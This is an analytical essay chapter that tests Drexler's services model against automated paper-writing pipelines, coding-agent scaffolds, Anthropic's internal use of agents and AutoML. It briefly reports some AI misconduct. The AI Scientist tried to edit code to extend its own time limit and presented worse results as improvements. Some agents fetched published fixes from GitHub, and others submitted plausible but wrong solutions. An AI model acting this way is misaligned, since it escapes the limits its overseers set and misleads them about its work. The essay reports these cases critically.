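No program can settle whether a machine-learning paper is worth reading in the way that a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. Paper-writing pipelines are meant to automate that judgement and all the work before it. A user supplies a topic, and the system chooses a question, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and reviews it. Developers copied these stages from human practice, so the pipelines are a good place to examine Drexler's claim that automation keeps the familiar division of research into visible tasks, and to ask whether the stages lasted because they helped.

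The best-known pipeline is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and academic collaborators. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version in August 2024, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented the second in April 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions.

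### From a template to a manuscript

The first version needs a template, a small working experiment written by a person, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. A general model proposes ways to extend the template, writes an experimental plan for each idea, and scores the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

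Next, the open-source coding assistant Aider edits the template and the system runs up to five experiments, revising the plan after each. If a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and has up to four more attempts. The system keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and Aider uses them to fill in a blank conference paper section by section. The model also searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds. Finally, a model given a reviewer's instructions scores the manuscript.

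| Stage | First version (2024) | Version without templates, as described in *Nature* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and novelty check | General model with Semantic Scholar | OpenAI's o3 with Semantic Scholar |
| Experiment code | Same model, working through Aider | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Running the code | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |
| Choosing what to try next | Same model, one experiment after another | Tree search, with GPT-4o picking promising branches |
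| Checking the figures | None | GPT-4o |
| Write-up | Same model, section by section | A reasoning model such as o1, in one pass and then revised |
| Review | GPT-4o | o4-mini |

Nobody trained a model for any of these stages. Ordinary software runs the experiments, searches the database and typesets the paper, and general models with different prompts do the rest. Even Aider is a scaffold around a general model. The *Nature* version looks more like a team of specialists because it assigns different models to different jobs, but the developers picked them for general qualities such as strong reasoning or low cost.

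Lu and colleagues estimated the cost at $10 to $15 per paper. In one batch, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 51 ideas about diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise) and turned 38 of them into complete papers for about $250. It completed only 20 papers from 52 ideas about language modelling. The automated reviewer gave Claude's papers average scores between 3.4 and 4.1 on the three topics tested, whereas papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, average about 6.

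The developers openly reported the system's faults. One paper it wrote presented a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors; the system had no way of knowing which ones had been used. When experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend its own time limit. This matters for the services model because a time limit doesn't bound a task if the system doing the task can change the limit.

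In an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system on a template they wrote for studying the energy use of recommendation systems. Five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The system classed several known ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a training technique. One experiment meant to save energy used more computation, but the system reported its better accuracy as a success. The manuscripts had a median of five citations, mostly to old work, and some still contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

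Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that a complete paper cost only $6 to $15 and took only 3.5 hours of human work. They used GPT-4o, which Lu and colleagues had found worse than Claude Sonnet 3.5 at this task, so the same scaffold could probably have done somewhat better with Sonnet.

### Replacing the template with a tree search

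A person who writes a template has already narrowed the topic, chosen the data and built a working experiment. The second version works without most of that help. It starts from a broad description of a topic, writes its own code and usually downloads public datasets.

An "experiment manager" takes the work through four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, the second when training has converged on at least two datasets, and the last two when their computing budget runs out.

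Within each stage, the system searches a tree in which every node is a program with its results. It expands several nodes at once, sometimes trying to repair a program that crashed and otherwise trying to improve the working program that a model judges most promising. A model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system treats a program with a misleading plot as one that needs repair. At the end of the stage, a model picks the best program as the starting point for the next stage, and the manager repeats the chosen experiments to measure how much the results vary.

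Yamada and colleagues added stages to the pipeline's experiments, explicitly to imitate how people work, but they simplified the writing by replacing the section-by-section procedure with a single draft and a round of revision by a reasoning model. So at least one visible division of labour disappeared as soon as the developers had models that could write a paper without it.

The evidence that more computation and newer models improve the papers is stronger than the evidence that the four stages do. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues report that papers scored higher when the tree search had more nodes and when the underlying model was newer. Sakana AI describes the second trend as a scaling law. Neither trend shows whether the four stages work better than a plain loop on the same budget, and the system's own automated reviewer produced the scores for both.

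### Three submissions to a workshop

The team submitted three manuscripts for human review to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop organisers and the conference leadership had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew all three, as it had promised to do regardless of the outcome.

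Passing was a modest achievement, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions and the main conference only 32%. The system produced about 20 ideas, and the researchers changed the prompt to get another 20 or so that were more practical, then chose three from the full set. They ran the whole pipeline several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They say they were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would, so one success in three is not an estimate of the success rate. The selection fits Drexler's fifth claim, because people still chose the topic and judged the output but stayed out of the research itself.

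The successful paper tested whether a network would cope better with new combinations of familiar parts if training penalised abrupt changes in its internal representations. The penalty didn't help. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. They also found that the text was unclear about where the penalty applied. It acted on the representations of the inputs, but readers could easily think it acted on the network's hidden states. One reviewer made this mistake in a published review that recommended acceptance. Peer reviewers mostly judge what a paper says, so a fluently written paper from a pipeline can pass review even if its experiments have serious faults.

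### How good is the automated reviewer?

The first automated reviewer, based on GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 65% on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the papers a conference accepted and those it rejected:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{FPR}) + (1 - \text{FNR})}{2}$$

FPR is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and FNR is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. The human figure comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. The comparison is approximate because the conferences differ.

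The version of the automated reviewer in *Nature* combines five reviews by o4-mini into one decision. It scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in the model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which can't have been. Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as human reviewers.

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers but makes different errors. It would accept 52% of the papers the conference rejected and reject 17% of the papers the conference accepted, whereas human reviewers would accept 17% and reject 52%. The automated reviewer's higher rate of false acceptances is a concern for a system that can write hundreds of papers a week. If one manuscript in ten were good enough to accept, only about 15% of the papers that passed the automated reviewer would be good, compared with about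 24% at the human error rates.

The reviewer's decisions also depend heavily on the choice of model. When Lu and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the reviewer without adjusting its threshold, it accepted 95% of the papers the conference had rejected. As with Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses, a rising score from a model is weak evidence that the science has improved.

### Pipelines that keep people involved

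Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues built in 2025, automates the same stages but lets a person step in between them. *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a survey of scientific agents by Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), places it in the same category as The AI Scientist-v2. In both systems, prompts set out the stages, the available tools and the model's roles, and the model gets no extra training. According to Ren and colleagues, people can easily inspect and edit a plan written this way, but it adapts poorly to problems its designers did not foresee.

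*CodeScientist* (2025) helps explain why people were still needed. It describes a similar pipeline with human input at five steps, including brief expert comments on ideas before the system plans experiments. In an early trial without people, the system repeated ideas, its experiments failed more often and its results were less convincing. Even with human help, it could not build 59% of its planned experiments. Dividing the work into stages was therefore useful in 2025 partly because it let people catch mistakes along the way.

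More structure can also help a system recover from failure by itself. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAGE, which modifies an existing pipeline, AutoResearchClaw, to consider several explanations when an experiment fails. Across 12 topics, SAGE scored 52.0, compared with 24.8 for the original pipeline and 48.2 for The AI Scientist-v2. The gain over the original came mainly from repairing experiments that would otherwise have produced no results. A single model, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the scoring, so the small lead over The AI Scientist-v2 is weak evidence that SAGE is better.

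### The Little Scientist tests the scientific method

None of these comparisons isolates the steps of the scientific method. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), independent researcher Travis Smith reports an experiment that does, although his system writes algorithms, not papers. He first built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict its score as a numerical range, write code, test it and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem.

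The task was to write a program that finds DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins attach to DNA. The agent's best program ranked real binding sequences above decoys with an average AUC of 0.842 across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. It also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the success. He registered the design in advance and compared ten arrangements, nearly all with ten runs each. All used the same model, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the same practice benchmark of 15 datasets. The simplest arrangement gave the agent only the problem, the testing interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. For comparison, Smith also collected about 200 independent attempts, each by a new agent that tried once and never saw its score.

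| Arrangement | Average practice score after 15 attempts | Tokens used | Best program on 53 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 6.9 million | 0.874 |
| Independent attempts, keeping the best of 15 | 0.846 | about 15 million | 0.876 (best of 197) |
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 111 million | 0.877 |

On the practice benchmark, the full method did worse than independent attempts and much worse than the minimal loop. An agent that had to fill in a worksheet at every step scored only 0.807. The predictions weren't much use either. Actual scores fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most of the wrong predictions were too high.

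On the held-out datasets, the differences almost disappeared. The minimal loop's lead came partly from overfitting to the practice benchmark. In one run of another arrangement, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the practice score kept rising. The safest conclusion is that the scientific-method steps used 16 times as many tokens for no benefit.

It is unclear how far this result generalises, because one researcher tested one model on one task, and that task has an automatic score, which most research questions lack. Ten runs were enough to distinguish the full method from the minimal loop, but Smith estimates that detecting the effects of individual parts would take 27 to 45. The finding that removing parts improved results is exploratory, because he had predicted that it would not. A stronger model might make better use of the steps, or need them even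 less.

The data don't establish Smith's further conclusion that agents only sample and recombine what they learned in training. If very different methods all reach about 0.875, the task may have little room for improvement. AgenticEvolve also improved at bin packing when its agent could design and run its own experiments. The two results are compatible if agents benefit from being able to investigate but not from following a prescribed order of steps.

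### Stages that make a paper checkable

The case for keeping the stages is stronger when the aim is a result that people can trust. Each stage of a pipeline builds on the one before, so a misread result can carry through to the analysis and conclusion, making the paper look consistent. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five systems, including The AI Scientist-v2 and their own. They reran the code, looked up the references and compared each description of a method with the code. Every system except their own had at least one systematic failure. In the worst cases, only 42% of a system's papers reported scores that the auditors could reproduce, 21% of its references didn't exist, or only 20% of its papers described the method the code used.

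ScientistOne, the Google team's own system, is one of the strongest pipelines of 2026. It keeps the familiar sequence of reading, experimenting and writing, but records evidence at each stage for later stages to check. It reads up to 100 full papers on a topic, then explores several solutions in parallel. Before writing the paper, it produces an outline that links every factual claim to a log entry, a score or a reference. Ordinary software checks that the evidence exists and that the scores match, and a model looks for exaggeration. After completing the draft, the system compares each claim with its source and rewrites or removes any that lack support.

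In the audit, all 337 of ScientistOne's references were real, all 12 scores that the auditors could check were reproducible, and 14 of 15 papers described their methods accurately. The system also matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, which were problems in computer systems such as assigning AI models to processors. However, Meng and colleagues designed both the system and the audit, and they built the system to meet the audit's standard. Every task also came with a fixed evaluator, so ScientistOne did not have to find a worthwhile research question.

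Drexler correctly predicted that automated research would remain divided into visible tasks, at least in these pipelines, but there is little evidence that the division improves performance as he expected. The developers copied the stages from human research, simplified the writing stage when better models allowed it, and never compared the whole pipeline with a single capable agent on the same budget. The clearest benefit of the division is that people and programs can check what passes from one stage to the next. This fits the weak reading of the services model, since general models do the work at every stage.

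Writing a paper also helps to preserve the stages of the pipeline, because a conventional paper needs a question, a method, results and references. Lu and colleagues chose to produce papers because people can read them and already have ways of judging them. A company that only wants a faster program or a better-trained model has much less reason to keep the stages.

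## Coding agents

Coding agents only have to produce working software, not papers, and the model can take its steps in any order. These agents are directly relevant to the forecast about AI research because much of that research is programming.

### How an agent fixes a bug

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold around an ordinary general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The paper illustrates the system with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function that sorts equations into types labelled some of them as sums of even powers without checking that all the powers were the same.

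The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of commands. At each step the model writes a brief thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command on a copy of the code and adds the output to the next prompt. The model usually begins by writing a short script that reproduces the bug, or by searching for the code responsible. In the SymPy example it opened a file of 3,093 lines, which it could view only 100 lines at a time. It wrote that the code needed a check on the powers, and replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version that had one. The scaffold runs a syntax checker on every edit, discards any edit with a serious error, and prompts the model to try again. From then on, most runs alternate between editing and running code until the model submits its work. Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21.

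The log of such a run records the reading, diagnosing, writing and testing, so a person can follow it afterwards. But one model does all four, and it can return to any of them when a test fails. Nobody has to define in advance what passes from the diagnosis step to the repair step.

### Fixed workflows and open loops in 2024

Researchers compared coding systems on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each system changes the project's code, and the project's tests check whether the change works. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the set, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which couldn't run code.

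Much of SWE-agent's success came from an interface built for the model. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with SWE-agent's commands and 11% with a plain Linux shell. Removing the editing command reduced the score to 10.3%, and removing only its syntax check reduced it to 15%. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, the score was 12%, lower than with no search tool (15.7%), because the model kept going to the next match until it had used up its budget.

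*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach, fixing the sequence of steps in advance and using the model only within them. The model first uses the project's file names to pick files likely to contain the bug, then picks classes and functions within them, then the places to edit. It writes several candidate patches, followed by tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary software runs these tests along with the project's existing ones to pick a patch. Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, the best result of any open-source system at the time. OpenAI adopted it to demonstrate the coding performance of GPT-4o and o1.

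Xia and colleagues had three objections to letting the model choose its own steps. Models used complicated tools incorrectly, they were confused by the number of possible actions, and they were bad at noticing their own mistakes, so one wrong step could spoil the rest of a run. *PatchPilot* (2025), which calls the two designs human-based and agent-based planning, points out, however, that a strictly sequential workflow can't go back and revise its diagnosis when all the patches fail.

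In 2024, a division of labour that people had designed and could inspect was better and cheaper, as Drexler would have expected, although one general model filled every role. But all three objections were about the limited abilities of models at the time, so the case for a fixed workflow would weaken if those abilities improved.

### Simpler scaffolds around better models

SWE-agent's developers later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly everything that had made the original successful. It gives the model only a shell and doesn't shorten the history when it grows long. This setup is close to the plain shell that scored seven points lower than SWE-agent in 2024. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models on equal terms. The comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

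The best test of what a scaffold adds is by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They also repeated many runs with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had mostly failed to do. In early runs with web access, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. These are some of the results on the 45 hardest tasks, with repeat runs after the commas:

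| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

The differences between rows are much larger than those between columns. When Liu and Han repeated a run unchanged, 13% of the hard tasks switched between pass and fail. The figure was also 13% when they changed the scaffold and 26% when they changed the model. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. When Claude Code lost its file-editing tools or was replaced with a version from a year earlier, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. In 2024, the editing command alone had added almost eight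 points.

Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences for any one model, and even the larger set reliably detects only gaps of about five points or more. But other studies had similar results. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found differences of 0 to 8 points, of which only the largest was distinguishable from noise. One of the scaffolds, OpenHands, delegates work to sub-agents and has explicit verification steps, but it solved exactly as many tasks as OpenCode, which has a single loop. OpenHands did much better on writing new programs (69% against 38%), but that category had only eight tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer work, in which each request builds on the code left by the last one. It ran four models in three fuller scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, and no model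 had a higher success rate in any of them than in mini-SWE-agent.

Scaffolds still matter in some situations. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context window to 20,480 tokens and found that shortening old tool results and intervening when the work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger window, results on the same benchmark were close with and without these changes. These gains came from managing the model's memory and replies, without splitting the job among specialists.

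The choice of scaffold has a larger effect on cost. Each step resends the whole conversation, so if the fixed instructions take $P$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more, a run of $n$ steps reads

$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps on the hard tasks in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If every step added 500 tokens, the lighter scaffold would read about 5.0 million tokens and the heavier one 4.4 million, because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Liu and Han did find that the lightest scaffold used the most tokens with that model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and solved no detectably larger share of tasks.

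Between 2024 and 2026, most of the structure people had designed for coding agents stopped improving results, which is the direction of change Ngo predicted. This is stronger evidence than the similar finding for evolutionary search, because the structures that lost their advantage include a workflow much like the one Drexler described, with separate steps for diagnosis, repair and validation. However, no study here compares Agentless itself with a plain loop around a 2026 model, and none of these systems used separately trained specialists.

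### Claude Code, Codex and further training

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each consist of a general model, a scaffold and a set of permissions. Both can hand part of a job to sub-agents, which are usually copies of the same model or a smaller related model. A sub-agent gets its own instructions and starts with an empty history, so it can read dozens of files and return a paragraph without filling the main agent's memory. The agents have different instructions and histories but mostly similar knowledge. The agent that divides the work needs to understand all of it, much like the overseer Ngo expected, and developers have mostly not split that role into bounded services.

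The models are general ones with extra training on code. Software suits reinforcement learning because tests can score each attempt automatically. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a general-purpose reasoning model that practised fixing bugs in one of several training stages, using a simplified version of Agentless's fixed workflow. OpenAI has sold coding versions of its models under separate names, but these have alternated with general versions as the leading models in the same series. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

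This training blurs the distinction between general and specialised models without removing it. A coding model has been trained on one kind of work far more than any other, but it keeps its other abilities. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the same three coding scaffolds on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. It passed about 88% of the spreadsheet tasks and 71% to 76% of the data analysis tasks. Both kinds of task are close to programming, so they show only some of the model's breadth. The Claude models that run in Claude Code also serve as ordinary chatbots.

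Drexler expected optimisation for a bounded task to remove whatever the task didn't need. It's hard to say what a coding task doesn't need. Fixing the SymPy bug takes some algebra, and the next bug report might concern tax rules or star catalogues, so broad knowledge is as useful in coding as in Drexler's own example of translation.

However, narrow training can make a model depend on the scaffold it was trained with. Kishanthan Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that models trained further on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. The further-trained models had specialised in a set of tools and formats more than in a subject.

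### Coding agents at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the Anthropic Institute, is the fullest account of how an AI company uses these agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

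In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

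Even a real speed-up in writing code would raise total output by less, because engineers also spend time on other things. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

which programmers call Amdahl's law. An engineer who used to spend half the day writing code, and now does that part eight times as fast, gets through about 1.8 times as much work.

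Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at staff requests without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

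Another Claude model classifies which sessions succeeded, and it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model it evaluates. Users also won't correct mistakes they don't notice, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. These problems make the 76% figure uncertain, but a rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss because of them.

### Independent evidence on productivity

METR (2026) has run the best-known experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment, from August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first experiment and 4% less for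 the other 47, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers the second experiment unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are presumably the tasks where AI helps most. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay also discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The experiments predate the models of 2026, so they can't confirm or refute Anthropic's recent figures.

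METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct check. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. They estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 figure covers research as well as coding. It is well below eight, or even four, as one would expect if coding is only part of what drives progress. Outsiders can't fully assess the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

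### METR's time horizons

METR is also the source of the most widely quoted measure of what coding agents can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty in terms of human working time, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner.

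Anthropic reports that the horizon of its models rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Across the industry, the horizon has been doubling about every four months. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

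The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, which METR had left out. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

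The tasks also represent a limited kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who set the human times were new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need far less time. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Even a 24-hour horizon wouldn't mean that an agent could replace an engineer for three eight-hour days.

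### Demand for general agents

Claude Code and Codex resemble the task-oriented agents that Drexler expected services to deliver, and are not AGI agents in his sense. A session normally starts with a user's request and ends with a result, and the agent can't retrain itself during it. Their success therefore doesn't refute his claim as he worded it.

Drexler's reasoning about demand has held up less well. Programmers pay for broad competence because they often can't predict which skills a job will need. According to METR, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the code changes recorded on GitHub by February 2026. METR also had trouble finding people who would work without AI, even for $50 an hour, which is good evidence of demand. GitHub handled about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Anthropic links this increase to AI-written code.

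Users now mostly determine how tightly a coding agent's task is bounded. The same product can fix one function or take a vague instruction to find out why a network is slow, and the second request leaves the agent to decide what the problem is. Drexler's distinction between a service and a general agent now applies to the request and the agent's permissions, rather than to two kinds of system that customers choose between.

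### Describing the work and judging it

Drexler predicted that people would move from implementation to describing tasks and judging results, and this part of his forecast fits coding best. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost four decades, who last wrote code by hand in late 2025 and now directs agents. Anthropic reports the same change across its engineering staff, who supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. The company still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research.

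This kind of guidance causes delay at Anthropic, though Drexler thought it need not. Claude writes code faster than people can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. Part of the judging has already passed to the model for the reason Ngo gave, that people who can't keep up slow the work down.

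There are still good reasons to keep people in the review. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that, in tests of connected requests, GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing protected tests in 26% of cases with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with the other scaffolds. The scaffold can also affect how easy a failure is to spot. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of 100 trials, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, which leaves a reviewer with less to work out.

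Agents remain weaker on tasks where no test can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is a normal part of METR's research, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

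## Machine-learning research

Improving an AI model mostly means changing its training code, running it and measuring the result. Coding agents can do much of that work, but someone still has to decide which changes are worth trying and what the results mean. Drexler wrote more about this kind of research than about any other, and tools already automated small parts of it in 2019.

### Searching a space that people defined

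These tools belong to the field of automated machine learning (AutoML). People list the options for one kind of decision, such as the settings of a training run, and a program searches for the best combination. Neural architecture search does the same for the design of a network. The program picks a design, trains it, measures its accuracy and uses the result to pick the next one. According to *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), architecture searches explore how to arrange a network's building blocks, but don't also optimise the measure of error, the training schedule or the way the data is varied.

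H2O AutoML, a tool for predicting one column of a table from the others, is a typical example. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program can try only six families of methods: random forests, linear models, two versions of boosted decision trees, neural networks, and ensembles that combine the others. It tests random points on a grid of settings fixed by people, because trying them all would take too long. It scores each model by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with a different split each time. Then it combines the best models from each family and ranks all the models.

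Tools like this match the strong reading of the services model closely, since each makes one kind of decision and can do nothing else.

### AIDE and the space of programs

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the company Weco AI, replaced the list of options with a general model that writes code. Their system, AIDE, looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

where $h(s)$ is the score of solution $s$ on validation data. In H2O, the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains only combinations that people allowed for. In AIDE, it contains any program the model can write.

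AIDE keeps its programs in a tree and chooses its next step by fixed rules. The model first drafts several different programs. If a program crashes, the model receives the error log and has a limited number of attempts to fix the program. Otherwise, AIDE usually picks the best working program and prompts the model to make exactly one change, such as using a different optimiser, so that the new score measures the effect of that change. Each prompt includes a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history.

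The developers tested AIDE on 16 contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. With GPT-4 Turbo, it beat 51% of the human entrants on average, compared with 41% for a person using ChatGPT and 35% for H2O. H2O had only ten minutes to search in each contest, so it might have done better with more time. GPT-4 Turbo's training data may also have included material about the contests, although AIDE's results were not significantly related to how recent a contest was.

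OpenAI built a larger test, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from 75 Kaggle contests and compared agents with the human leaderboards. Engineers picked the contests from 586 candidates, and agents have 24 hours for each (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). The best combination in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, reached at least bronze-medal level in 16.9% of the contests. That score is now out of date. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a system that beat all its baselines on every measure in the benchmark.

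AIDE's structure greatly improved the results of 2024 models. GPT-4o reached medal level in 8.7% of contests with AIDE and 4.4% with the general coding scaffold OpenHands. On the 22 easiest contests, o1-preview's rate was 36.4% with AIDE and 7.6% without it.

But much simpler methods have since matched AIDE. Gideoni and colleagues tried conditioned sampling, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, on ten of the contests. It did at least as well as AIDE in six, and both methods reached medal level in five. Independent sampling did at least as well as AIDE in only two. Showing the model earlier programs therefore evidently helps, but AIDE's tree and rules may add little beyond that, though ten contests are too few to be sure. On programming contests, Xu and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between AIDE and plain refinement when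 each search could use 50 public test cases.

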